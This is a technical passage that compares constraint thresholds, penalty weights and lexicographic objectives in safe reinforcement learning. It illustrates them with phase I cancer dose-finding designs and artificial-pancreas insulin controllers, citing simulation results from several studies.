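Critics of constraints also say that a threshold is as arbitrary as a weight. Ray and colleagues describe the threshold as a setting that a person selects, and they don't derive the limit of 25 unsafe steps in their experiments. The critics are right in principle, since a limit implies a weight on risk, but people often have something to compare a threshold with, such as the accident rate of the system that the agent will replace. A designer can also use both numbers by training to a threshold, reading the implied weight from the Lagrange multiplier, and rejecting the threshold if nobody would accept that weight.

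A more serious objection is that a limit divides harm into acceptable and unacceptable, although harm varies gradually. With a toxicity limit of 0.25, a treatment with benefit 0.60 and toxicity 0.25 ranks above one with benefit 0.59 and toxicity 0.01. A treatment with benefit 0.10 and toxicity 0.25 also ranks above one with benefit 0.95 and toxicity 0.26. Ray and colleagues' ranking of agents in Safety Gym likewise places an agent that exceeds the limit below one that meets it, however much better the first performs. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint can draw a sharper boundary than the problem warrants, and note that practitioners often tolerate small violations. Practitioners can hardly avoid this, because estimating a toxicity near 0.25 to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 7,200 patients.

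Some researchers in AI safety worry more about the cost function than about the threshold. An agent can do serious harm if its designer describes the harm wrongly, and Ray and colleagues report the criticism that constraints only move this problem from the reward to the cost. In one of Safety Gym's Goal environments, for example, the agent incurs no cost for hitting a vase, so it could smash the vase in every episode and still satisfy a cost limit of zero.

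A constraint can fail when the cost signal misses some of the harm, but so can a penalty weight, because both formulas use the same cost. If a delivery robot's sensors miss half of its collisions, a penalty of 50 for each recorded collision amounts to only 25 for each real one on average, and a limit of 0.1 recorded collisions on average allows 0.2 real ones.

Ray and colleagues reply that designers can learn costs from human judgments, just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that it is easier to learn what to do and what to avoid separately, because the split gives the learning algorithm correct information about the problem. They report no experiment testing this. A more modest benefit of a separate cost is that a reviewer can look for missing harms without understanding the whole reward.

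### Between a weight and a limit

*Lexicographic ordering* compares options on safety first and considers reward only to break ties, as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. Shakerinava and colleagues derive it from their Safety First axiom, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome makes a lottery worse than every safe one. The axiom violates continuity but keeps independence. As a result, with suitable discounting, some deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, as in an ordinary Markov decision process.

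In a path-planning example, Shakerinava and colleagues' lexicographic agent goes around an unsafe region, while an agent with a fixed penalty cuts through it. A constraint with a threshold of zero also produces the longer route. If no completely safe route existed, no policy would satisfy that constraint, but the lexicographic agent would take the route with the least risk.

The drawback of a lexicographic ordering is that no benefit can justify any added risk. Given the three doses, a doctor who follows it always chooses the low one, and never treats anybody if giving no drug is an option. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the ordering suits only objectives that people can't trade off, and that such cases may be less common in practice. Estimates of risk from data also almost never tie exactly, so reward would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues mention an earlier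 algorithm that lets reward count again by allowing some slack in each objective, but someone has to choose the amount of slack, which acts as a threshold.

Designers can also combine a limit with a weight that applies below it:

maximise J_r(π) − w·J_c(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Combining a limit with a penalty weight w gives the agent a reason to reduce harm that is already within the limit. If the doctor must give every patient the same dose and the toxicity limit is 0.25, the medium dose is best for any w below 1 and the low dose is best for any w above 1. With the weight alone, the high dose would be best for any w below 10/7. With the limit in place, a badly chosen weight can still waste benefit or cause avoidable harm, but it can't justify a toxicity above 0.25. The drawback is that the designer has to defend both the limit and the weight.

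Another way to soften the limit is to penalize only the toxicity above it. Suppose the doctor loses 5 units of benefit for each unit of toxicity above 0.25. C then scores 0.50 − 5 × 0.10 = 0, and a mixture of two thirds A and one third C scores 0.40, the same as B. That mixture is now the point of indifference that continuity requires. Independence still fails, because half A and half C scores 0.30 while half B and half C scores 0.45.

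| Formulation | A or B alone | A or B, each mixed evenly with C | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight, w = 0.5 | A | A | Holds | Holds |
| Limit of 0.25 | A | B | Fails | Fails |
| Limit of 0.25, with w = 0.5 below it | A | B | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty of 5 on the excess over 0.25 | A | B | Fails | Holds |
| Lexicographic, toxicity first | B | B | Holds | Fails |

The fixed weight is the only formulation in the table that satisfies both axioms, and the only one that treats toxicities of 0.24 and 0.26 as differing just in degree. But if a regulator has promised the public that toxicity will not exceed 0.25, the purpose of the rule is to allow 0.24 and forbid 0.26, and a doctor who satisfies both axioms may still break that promise.

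## Dose-finding trials

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people, and in cancer medicine its main purpose is to find a dose for later trials. Doctors give increasing doses to small groups of patients and watch for a *dose-limiting toxicity*, a side effect severe enough to rule out a higher dose. The *maximum tolerated dose* is the highest dose whose probability of causing such a side effect is at or below a stated target. The target is often as high as 25% or 33%, because conventional chemotherapy usually works better at higher doses.

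A dose-finding trial is safe exploration with very little data. These trials traditionally enroll roughly 30 to 50 patients (Lee, 2026, *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*). Many of the patients have run out of other treatments and hope to benefit from this one.

In the common *3+3 design*, three patients receive a dose, and the trial moves to the next higher dose if none has a dose-limiting toxicity. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the trial moves up if all three avoid it. Any other result ends the escalation, and the next lower dose becomes the recommended dose. A dose that causes such toxicity in 40% of patients passes this test 31% of the time, while a dose that causes it in 20% fails 29% of the time. The design also does not use what earlier doses showed about the shape of the toxicity curve.

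### Limiting the chance of an overdose

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) proposed *escalation with overdose control*, which uses all the results so far. It starts from a model in which toxicity rises with dose and from a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose. Bayes' rule updates the distribution as results come in, and the updated version is the *posterior*. An older method, continual reassessment, gives the next patient the posterior mean. Overdose control gives the highest dose x that satisfies

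P(maximum tolerated dose < x, given the results so far) ≤ ω

The *feasibility bound* ω is the permitted probability of an overdose, meaning a dose above the maximum tolerated one, whether or not the patient has a reaction. With ω = 0.25, the chosen dose is the 25% quantile of the posterior for the maximum tolerated dose. The trial therefore has two thresholds, the target for how much toxicity is acceptable and ω for how sure the doctors must be that a dose meets that target.

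Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, show that the same dose also minimises an expected loss. If M is the maximum tolerated dose, the loss is

ω·(M − x) if x is below M
(1 − ω)·(x − M) if x is above M

To see why, let F(x) be the posterior probability that M is below x, and raise the dose by a small amount h. If M is below x, the loss grows by (1 − ω)·h, and otherwise it falls by ω·h. The expected change is

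h·[(1 − ω)·F(x) − ω·(1 − F(x))] = h·[F(x) − ω]

Raising the dose therefore reduces the expected loss until F(x) reaches ω, which happens at the highest dose the limit allows. With ω = 0.25, each milligram of overdose counts three times as much as a milligram of underdose, since 0.75/0.25 = 3.

Suppose the posterior makes every value of M between 100 and 300 mg equally likely.

| Next dose | Probability of overdose | Average underdose | Average overdose | Expected loss |
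|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 0% | 100 mg | 0 mg | 25.0 |
| 150 mg | 25% | 56.25 mg | 6.25 mg | 18.75 |
| 200 mg | 50% | 25 mg | 25 mg | 25.0 |

The averages count patients without an underdose or overdose as zero. Continual reassessment would choose the posterior mean of 200 mg, while overdose control chooses 150 mg.

In most of the problems in earlier sections, finding the weight that matched a threshold required solving the problem first. Here the ratio of the overdose weight to the underdose weight is always (1 − ω)/ω, whatever the drug. Doctors who find a 10% chance of overdose reasonable (ω = 0.1) can see that they are counting overdoses nine times as heavily as underdoses, and can reconsider either number. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010) recommends discussing such asymmetries with clinicians because doing so makes the trial's goals explicit.

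However, the loss is measured in units of dose rather than in the effects that patients care about. As Bartroff and Lai point out, a dose well above M may be only slightly more toxic than the target if the toxicity curve is flat there. They describe an alternative loss based on the gap between the dose's toxicity and the target. Minimising that loss does not in general give a fixed quantile, so it no longer matches an overdose limit. They add that the loss from underdosing should ideally be the benefit that the patient misses, which requires data on whether the drug works.

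The match also covers only one dose decision at a time. A low dose protects the next patient but may reveal little about M, which leaves later patients worse off. Bartroff and Lai propose adding a term to the current patient's expected loss: λ times the expected loss of one future patient, who receives the best dose given the current patient's result. The current patient's dose then departs from the safest guess to gather information. They let λ exceed 1 because the one future patient represents many. Choosing λ therefore requires deciding how much risk a present patient should take for later ones.

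Some trials raise ω from a low value to 0.5 as they proceed. At 0.5, an overdose counts no more than an underdose of the same size, so for the same uncertainty about the right dose, the last patients are less protected from overdose than the first. In simulations, Bartroff and Lai found that this schedule sometimes violated *coherence*, the rule that the dose should not rise right after a patient has a toxic reaction or fall right after a patient has none.

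### Scoring benefit and toxicity together

Thall and Cook (2004) designed trials that record both benefit and toxicity. Before the trial, doctors name several pairs of benefit and toxicity probabilities that they consider equally good, and the designers draw a curve through them. Each of the other curves in the same family connects pairs that are equally good, but better or worse than those on the first curve. During the trial, a model estimates both probabilities for each dose, and the next patients receive the dose whose estimated pair lies on the best curve.

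One common way to draw these curves uses E\*, the lowest acceptable probability of benefit for a harmless drug, and T\*, the highest acceptable toxicity for a drug that always works. A dose with benefit E and toxicity T then scores

1 − { [(1 − E)/(1 − E\*)]^r + [T/T\*]^r }^(1/r)

The doctors' other pair determines the exponent r. With r = 1, the score ranks doses as a fixed weight w = (1 − E\*)/T\* would. With a larger r, the curves bend, and the extra efficacy needed to offset one more unit of toxicity varies along them.

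The three doses from the first section show the effect this bending can have. Suppose E\* is 0.20 and T\* is 0.40, so the corresponding fixed weight is 2.

| Dose | Benefit | Toxicity | Score with r = 1 | Score with r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Medium | 0.45 | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.15 |
| High | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.25 | −0.03 |

With r = 2, the medium dose scores highest, although no fixed weight can select it when every patient gets the same dose. A composite objective can therefore select that dose without a threshold, as long as it isn't a plain weighted sum. The exponent also describes how the doctors trade benefit against toxicity. At r = 2, they consider a 52% chance of benefit with 32% toxicity as good as a 20% chance of benefit with no toxicity. At r = 1, they would accept only 16% toxicity for the same 52% chance of benefit.

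Thall and Cook's design also includes limits. It excludes doses that are probably too toxic or probably not effective enough, and uses the curves only to rank the rest. The design can be difficult to use in practice because it requires data on whether the drug has worked, and a tumour may take months to shrink.

### Learning which doses to allow

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, treat dose finding as a *bandit* problem, in which each decision is a separate one-step episode. They maximise the expected number of patients who benefit, subject to

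P(fraction of patients with toxicity ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

where θ is the toxicity target and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. Their algorithm, SEEDA, first tries every dose once. It then uses the results to estimate a single number, a, that fixes the whole toxicity curve. Before each further decision, it lists the doses that could meet the target, given a margin of error in a, and chooses the one with the highest optimistic estimate of benefit.

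The first step is hard to defend in a real trial because a patient gets the highest dose before there is any evidence that it is tolerable. SafeOpt instead starts from a setting known to be safe and works outwards. SEEDA's margin of error is also permissive. In Shen and colleagues' model, a larger *a* means lower toxicity at every dose, and SEEDA adds the margin to its estimate of *a*, so doses look safer than the data suggest. DOPE makes them look more harmful. The paper's lemmas fit this reading, since safe doses stay on the list with high probability from the start, but unsafe ones drop off reliably only after enough patients.

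In the main simulation, the toxicity limit θ was 0.35 and the six doses had toxicities of 0.01, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.60. Benefit was 0.10 at dose 1, 0.35 at dose 2 and 0.60 from dose 3 upwards. Dose 3 was the best choice, dose 4 was safe but more toxic with no extra benefit, and doses 5 and 6 were over the limit. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulated trials. SEEDA-Plateau is a version of SEEDA that uses the fact that benefit levels off. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit method, used here with toxicity considered only in the final recommendation.

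| Method | Recommended dose 3 | Recommended dose 4 | Recommended dose 5 or 6 | Patients given dose 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | 47.2% | 47.4% | 4.4% | 17.2% |
| SEEDA-Plateau | 86.6% | 10.4% | 0% | 15.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 44.6% | 35.4% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| Continual reassessment | 0% | 33.8% | 66.2% | 63.0% |
| 3+3 | 12.0% | 17.6% | 68.0% | 22.6% |

SEEDA splits almost evenly between doses 3 and 4 because both satisfy the constraint and have the same benefit, and nothing in its objective favours the less toxic one. Any positive weight on toxicity would break the tie in favour of dose 3. SEEDA-Plateau breaks it with a separate rule that looks for the lowest dose at which benefit stops rising.

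The 0.35 limit on average toxicity has surprisingly little effect here. Calculated from the share of patients on each dose, average toxicity is about 0.20 for SEEDA and about 0.32 for Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling meets the limit even though it gives nearly half the patients a dose with toxicity above 0.35, because the less toxic doses given to other patients lower the average. SEEDA protects more patients because it screens each dose, which the stated constraint doesn't require.

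The comparison with older designs is less fair than it looks. Continual reassessment aims for the dose whose toxicity is closest to 0.35, so by that standard it is right to choose dose 5, with a toxicity of 0.45, over a dose with a toxicity of 0.20. The 3+3 rule described above would recommend dose 5 or 6 in only about 13% of trials with these toxicities, but Shen and colleagues' version recommends the last dose used before stopping, which may be the one that caused the toxicity.

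The simulated trials were also large. The main text describes 300 groups of three patients, while the supplement gives n = 100 for these percentages. In two further tests, Shen and colleagues fitted the benefit curves to real trial data but had to simulate toxicity because the data did not include it.

### A transformer with a toxicity penalty

*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (Yuan, 2026) puts toxicity in the reward instead. The policy is a transformer, a type of neural network that can process lists of different lengths, so one trained policy can run trials with 4, 6, 8 or 10 doses. After each group of three patients, the policy moves down one dose, stays at the same dose or moves up one. Moving down from the lowest dose stops the trial. A full trial enrolls six times as many patients as there are doses, and a fixed statistical rule then picks the final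 dose from the results.

The agent learned entirely in simulated trials, so its training harmed no patients. A trial scores 1 for the right final decision, which may be that no dose is acceptable, and −1 for a wrong recommendation or for stopping when an acceptable dose exists. Each dose-limiting toxicity subtracts 0.05. Under this scoring, one extra toxicity is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a right decision by at least 2.5 percentage points.

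Yuan compared the policy with several standard designs, including the *Bayesian optimal interval design*, or BOIN. BOIN compares the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with two boundaries calculated before the trial. With a target of 0.30 and the usual settings, the boundaries are about 0.24 and 0.36. After three patients at a new dose, the trial moves to a higher dose if none had a toxicity, stays at the same dose if one did, and moves to a lower dose if two or three did. BOIN can also exclude doses that appear too toxic.

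All the methods in the table choose the final dose by the same rule. The results in the two transformer columns come from training with the same learning rate and are averages over five runs, each tested on 5,000 simulated trials.

| Outcome | Transformer, penalty 0.05 | Transformer, no penalty | BOIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right final decision | 56.1% | 59.5% | 58.8% |
| Selected a dose above the maximum tolerated one | 17.2% | 22.9% | 22.0% |
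| Dose-limiting toxicities per trial | 6.5 | 9.8 | 8.2 |
| Patients given an unsafe dose | 17.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
| Stopped although a dose was acceptable | 3.5% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The penalised transformer has a higher average reward than BOIN, −0.130 against −0.172. This shows that training worked, but it is weak evidence about which design is better for patients. Yuan trained the transformer to maximise this reward, while BOIN's rules do not use it, and Yuan also chose how much the reward subtracts for each toxicity.

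The ranking of the transformer and BOIN depends on the toxicity penalty, which Yuan didn't derive from any clinical judgement. Without the penalty, the same trials would score about 0.196 for the transformer and 0.240 for BOIN. With a penalty of 0.02 per toxicity, the scores would be about 0.065 and 0.075, so BOIN would still be ahead. The transformer scores higher only if the penalty exceeds about 0.026 per toxicity, though a transformer trained with a penalty of 0.02 might do better when scored with that penalty. Yuan warns against reading total reward as a general measure of clinical performance and calls for a penalty based on an explicit safety or utility criterion.

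The penalty makes the search for the right dose less reliable. Per 1,000 trials, the penalised transformer makes 27 fewer correct decisions than BOIN but causes about 1,700 fewer dose-limiting toxicities. This trade-off looks excellent for the patients in the trial, but a wrong dose may harm or undertreat everyone in later trials. The transformer recommends a dose above the maximum tolerated one less often than BOIN does. It also stops more trials that had an acceptable dose, which could deprive patients of a useful drug.

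Removing the penalty gives slightly more accurate decisions than BOIN, but with more toxicity. Interpolating linearly between the penalised and unpenalised results gives an accuracy of 57.9% at BOIN's toxicity level, or 59.0% with Yuan's other learning rate. BOIN's accuracy, 58.8%, lies between the two. Yuan therefore claims that the trade-off is controllable, not that the method outperforms the standard designs. The penalised transformer's accuracy also varied between training runs, from about 53.8% to 58.1% at the learning rate in the table. In trials with eight or ten doses, it was less accurate than the standard designs.

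### Limits on what happens to each patient

Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, limit the toxicity that each patient actually experiences instead of an average. Their algorithm sees a patient's characteristics before choosing a dose, and keeps

P(this patient's cost ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

where τ is the threshold. They assume that a dose of strength g, between 0 and 1, multiplies both the expected cost and its random variation. For a patient whose expected cost at full strength is c, the limit holds if

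g·[c + κ·√(2·log(1/δ))] ≤ τ

where κ measures the size of the random variation. The algorithm doesn't know c, so it uses a pessimistic estimate.

Suppose c is 0.5, κ is 0.2 and τ is 0.5. A limit on the expected cost allows full strength, but about half of such patients would then exceed τ if the variation is symmetric. The formula allows a strength of only 0.51 to keep each patient within τ with 95% probability. If the variation follows a normal distribution, a strength of 0.60 would meet the same requirement, but the formula also covers other distributions.

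In simulations with 10,000 decisions, Dragazis and Pacchiano's algorithm exceeded the threshold in about 0.02% of cases. A method that limited only the expected cost exceeded it in 13% to 24%, depending on the threshold. The comparison doesn't measure lost benefit, although in their model a weaker dose reduces benefit as well as violations. Dragazis and Pacchiano also tested the algorithm on battery data, with electric current in place of the dose and temperature in place of toxicity, but not on patients.

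The algorithm doesn't need a dose already known to be safe, because a dose of zero causes no harm in the model. But it must know the relationship between dose and strength, as well as bounds on the random variation and on the unknown effects of patient characteristics. Earlier studies might supply this information for an established drug, but nobody has it for a new one, which is largely why phase I trials are run.

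A limit of this kind also requires toxicity to be measured on a scale. If toxicity is recorded only as yes or no, keeping each patient free of it with 95% probability is the same as setting a target toxicity rate of 5%. In the three-dose example, only the low dose would meet that target.

### Side effects that the count misses

Most designs use only whether each patient had a dose-limiting toxicity within a fixed period. This loses information that could warn doctors earlier. Suppose a toxicity score of 3 counts as dose-limiting. Three patients with scores of 2.9 and three with scores of 0.1 both give a count of zero dose-limiting toxicities, but only the second group gives much reassurance about the next dose.

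Lee models the score itself and applies overdose control to the result. In simulated trials with 45 planned patients and seven toxicity curves, Lee compared two flexible models with three that assume a particular curve. The flexible models had the lowest average error in the final dose on four of the seven curves, all four of them nonlinear. They assume that scores vary by about the same amount at every dose. If variation grows with the dose, as Dragazis and Pacchiano assume, they can underestimate the risk at high doses.

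Late toxicity is harder to correct because reactions that appear after the observation period are missing from the data every method relies on. This weakens both limits and penalties, as the delivery robot's unrecorded collisions did. If half of the reactions come late, a dose that harms 40% of patients appears to harm 20% and passes a limit of 25%. Waiting longer between groups helps but lengthens the trial. Some designs instead use data from patients still under observation, for example by counting a patient who is halfway through the period without a reaction as half a patient without toxicity. Yuan mentions a version of BOIN for late reactions, but in the transformer's simulated trials every result is known before the next dose decision.

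### FDA guidance on choosing a dose

For many newer cancer drugs, the maximum tolerated dose may be the wrong dose to look for. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains why in its final guidance of August 2024, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*. Drugs that act on a specific molecular pathway may work just as well at lower doses, and patients may take them for months or years. Over that time, a side effect that seems minor in a short trial, such as persistent mild diarrhoea, can make people stop treatment and lose its benefit.

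A limit on toxicity is not enough when benefit levels off below the maximum tolerated dose, as it does at dose 3 in Shen and colleagues' example. Overdose control does not favor staying at dose 3, because its loss treats any dose below the maximum tolerated one as an underdose. To avoid raising the dose for no gain, a design needs to record benefit and count lower toxicity as an improvement even below the limit.

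The FDA's definition of an optimised dosage allows both ways of handling risk. The dosage can maximise the overall balance of benefit and risk, which is a composite objective, or it can provide the desired effect with as little toxicity as possible. The second option places the constraint on benefit rather than toxicity, and minimises toxicity subject to that constraint.

The guidance recommends comparing several dosages before approval, preferably by assigning patients to them at random. The comparison should cover severe reactions and how many patients interrupt, reduce or stop treatment. It need not be large enough to prove statistically that one dosage is better. Sponsors should also set rules in advance for pausing the trial or closing a group if toxicity is excessive. These recommendations are not binding, but the FDA can halt a trial whose dosage lacks adequate justification. The guidance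 does not cover the starting dose of a first trial in humans. In November 2026 the agency issued *Early-Phase IND Protocol Recommendations for Solid Tumors*, a draft that covers early trials, including first trials in humans.

The 2024 guidance sets no universal toxicity target and no weight for trading toxicity against benefit. It says that acceptable toxicity depends on factors including the drug, the disease and the stage of development. Trial teams agree on a target in advance, while the 3+3 design implies a target of about a third, according to Bartroff and Lai. In Thall and Cook's design, doctors specify the trade-off themselves, so the judgement is at least recorded. But patients with the same cancer may disagree about how much toxicity a given chance of benefit is worth, and a trial that uses one target or one set of trade-off curves for everyone cannot match all their preferences.

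## Repeated dosing: insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. They need dosing decisions every day for life, and each dose changes the effect of the next. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages their health over years. Too much causes *hypoglycaemia*, or low blood glucose, which can lead to coma or death within hours. The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre). An *artificial pancreas* links a glucose sensor to a pump through a program that chooses the dose, often every five minutes. Researchers have trained reinforcement learning agents to choose these doses.

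The agent has to cope with a long delay between a dose and its effect. According to *Shortcomings in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Forecasting* (2024), the default adult settings of Loop, an open-source artificial pancreas, assume that a dose has its peak effect after 75 minutes and keeps working for six hours. In *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, Bequette, Cameron and colleagues (2016) point out that control is also one-sided, because a pump can add insulin but can't take it back.

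Suppose one unit of insulin eventually lowers a patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. At a reading of 250, two units would bring it down to 150. Half an hour later the reading has barely moved, so an agent that looks only at the latest reading gives two more units, and glucose ends up at 50. The agent can avoid this only if its state includes recent doses or *insulin on board*, an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses has yet to act.

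### A risk score as the reward

In the composite approach, the agent's reward is minus a risk score that covers both high and low glucose. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, used a score that Magni and colleagues had proposed in 2007. For a reading of b mg/dL,

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

The score is 0 at about 139 and rises on both sides. At 70, the expression in square brackets is −1.581, and at 280 it is +1.581, so both readings score 25. (Fox and colleagues state this result correctly, but the formula in their paper has a misplaced bracket and a slightly different constant. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) prints the version above.)

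An older score by Kovatchev and colleagues has the same form, with constants 1.509, 1.084 and 5.381, but it rates the severity of low glucose differently.

| Low reading | Equally bad high reading, Kovatchev | Equally bad high reading, Magni |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 180 | 280 |
| 50 | 250 | 400 |

Each score therefore weights low glucose against high glucose. Under Kovatchev's score, an hour at 70 is as bad as an hour at 180, while under Magni's it is as bad as seven hours at 180. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* calls Magni's score an established metric, and *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) calls Kovatchev's clinically validated. A designer who picks either score also picks its trade-off between high and low glucose, perhaps without noticing.

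A simpler reward is 1 for a reading in the target range and 0 otherwise, so that the agent maximises *time in range*. Lowering a reading from 350 to 250 earns nothing under this reward. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) reports that it gave agents too little information about high glucose, and that they sometimes failed to bring glucose down after meals. But Magni's score was also one of the two rewards in that paper's comparison that correlated least with time in range and time below range.

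### A penalty for dangerous readings

Fox and colleagues' reward is never positive, and their simulation stops when glucose falls below 10 or rises above 1,000. Without a further penalty, an agent could increase its total reward by killing the patient, so they subtract 100,000 when this happens. With their discount factor of 0.99, the total penalty is 2,500 for keeping a patient at 70 forever and about 40,000 for keeping one at 10, so ending the episode at once is worse than anything that could follow if the patient survives.

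In tests on six virtual patients, the penalty reduced catastrophic failures (glucose below 5) from 4.2% to 0.2% of ten-day runs, but it also made returns less consistent during training. When Fox and colleagues adapted an already stable agent to a new patient, they dropped the penalty and instead added 100 to every reward. This makes the reward positive at any reading between about 36 and 570, so the agent gains by keeping the patient alive.

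*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* applies its penalty of 15,000 at a much higher glucose level, to any predicted reading of 39 or below. The penalty's stated purpose is to force very cautious dosing when glucose is falling and a lot of insulin is still active.

Fox and colleagues tested their agents on 30 virtual patients and compared them with tuned PID controllers, a common basis for commercial systems. The table gives medians over ten-day runs.

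| Controller | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID, meals unannounced | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% |
| Learned, meals unannounced | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% |
| PID, meals announced | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% |
| Learned, meals announced | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% |

The learned controllers hardly improve time in range. They mainly reduce time at low glucose and increase time at high glucose, as one would expect from a reward that penalizes an hour at 70 as much as seven hours at 180.

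The penalty was not enough to make the agents safe. When Fox and colleagues tested the last version of each agent from training, almost half of the runs ended in catastrophic failure. When they instead chose the version with the lowest risk score on separate validation runs, nearly a fifth of the runs still failed. They then discarded every version that had let glucose fall below 30 in validation and chose the lowest-risk version from the rest, which reduced the failure rate to 0.07%. Discarding those versions is a constraint, applied when choosing between trained agents, and the low failure rate depended on it.

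None of this training could have been done on people. Each agent used 16.5 years of simulated data per patient, and every version from the first 50 rounds of training (about 2.7 years of data) failed catastrophically in more than 17% of runs.

### Limits on glucose and insulin

Doctors already state some glucose goals as thresholds. The 2019 international consensus on time in range recommends that most adults with type 1 diabetes spend less than 4% of their time, or about an hour a day, below 70 mg/dL. Designers can limit time below range directly, or limit the insulin that causes it. *Optimal regulation of blood glucose level in Type I diabetes* (2019) does both by keeping glucose between two bounds and capping the rate and total amount of insulin. Within those limits, its controller minimises a weighted sum of Kovatchev's score and the amount of drugs used.

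Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) report the largest recent test of constrained training in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained eight constrained algorithms, including CPO, RCPO and PPO-Lagrangian, on one virtual patient per age group and tested them on nine others from the same group. One algorithm never learned to control glucose. For the other seven, average time in range across type 1 and type 2 diabetes was 83% to 89% on the training patients and 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the new ones.

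The constraint in these experiments allowed long periods of low glucose. It limited a cost that is a weighted sum of terms for low glucose, high glucose and rapid changes. By the published formula, a steady reading of 60 adds about 0.5 to the cost per five-minute step, and the limit was 100 for a one-day episode. An agent could therefore keep a patient at 60 for about 16 hours a day and still satisfy the constraint. The study is good evidence that safety on one patient may not carry over to another. It can't show whether a constraint works better than a tuned fixed penalty, because the reward also depended on the same risk formula and Kwon and colleagues did not train an agent with such a penalty.

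They also tested two safeguards that act after training. One uses fixed rules like those in commercial pumps. It blocks insulin doses when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces the patient to eat when it is below 70. It forces a correction dose when glucose is above 250 and insulin on board is under 2 units. The other safeguard predicts the patient's glucose after each possible dose and discourages doses that lead too low or too high. The results below are for type 1 diabetes.

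| Algorithm and safeguard | In range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, none | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
| CPO, fixed rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO, prediction | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, none | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, fixed rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian, prediction | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

(The rows don't add up to 100%, so the event rates are not simply the time spent outside the range.)

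Kwon and colleagues favour the predictive safeguard, which gives more time in range and a lower Kovatchev score. The fixed rules prevent more low-glucose events, especially with CPO. Someone who gives low glucose as much weight as it has in Magni's score might prefer the fixed rules for CPO, so even the choice between these two safeguards depends on how heavily low glucose is weighted.

The predictive safeguard rejects doses that would take predicted glucose below 80 mg/dL, which is 10 above the clinical limit. If the prediction is too high by at most 10 with probability 1 − α, a theorem guarantees that an allowed dose keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least that probability over the prediction period. But on unseen type 1 patients, the average prediction error was larger than this margin, at about 13 mg/dL for adults, 16 for adolescents and 30 for children. The safeguard also makes rejected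 doses less likely but still possible, and it stops checking predictions while glucose is between 60 and 80. Because of these limits, the evidence for the safeguard comes from the simulations rather than the theorem.

A safeguard also has to predict far enough ahead. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) simulates 30 minutes of treatment and filters the predicted paths for safety. With Loop's default settings, a dose would not reach its peak effect until 45 minutes after the simulated period ends.

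### Penalties and limits together

*Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* (2026) trains a policy on the records of six real patients, with no new trials on them. Between 80 and 180, the reward falls gradually as glucose moves away from 120, reaching −0.25 at worst. Outside that range it is always −10, so a reading of 40 receives the same penalty as one of 181. A separate cap limits insulin to 0.09 units per minute (5.4 units an hour), the highest rate in those patients' records, whatever the patient's weight. For one of Fox and colleagues' virtual children, who needs about 17 units a day, the cap would allow a full day's insulin in just over three hours.

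Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, combine a penalty on the worst predicted outcomes with fixed bounds on doses. Their controller predicts many possible futures for each plan, including sensor and pump errors. It penalises the squared distance of glucose from the target range, with a larger weight for low glucose. It then scores each plan by roughly the CVaR of its cost, for example over the worst 20% of those futures. It also penalises disagreement between its prediction models. If the chosen dose falls outside the bounds, a safety layer adjusts it to fit.

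In 10 virtual patients, average time in range was 77.6% and time below range was 3.8%, just under the consensus limit. But the worst-affected patients spent 11.0% of their time below range. When 5% of sensor readings went missing at random, that figure rose to 37.4%, or about nine hours a day.

The tail and variance terms reduced time below range by 2.3 percentage points on average, and by 7.4 points in the worst-affected patients, compared with planning for the average outcome. Despite the extra caution, they also increased time in range by 2.8 points. However, in the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the safety layer changed every dose the planner proposed, so the fixed bounds may explain much of the patients' outcomes.

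### Severe events, patients and meals

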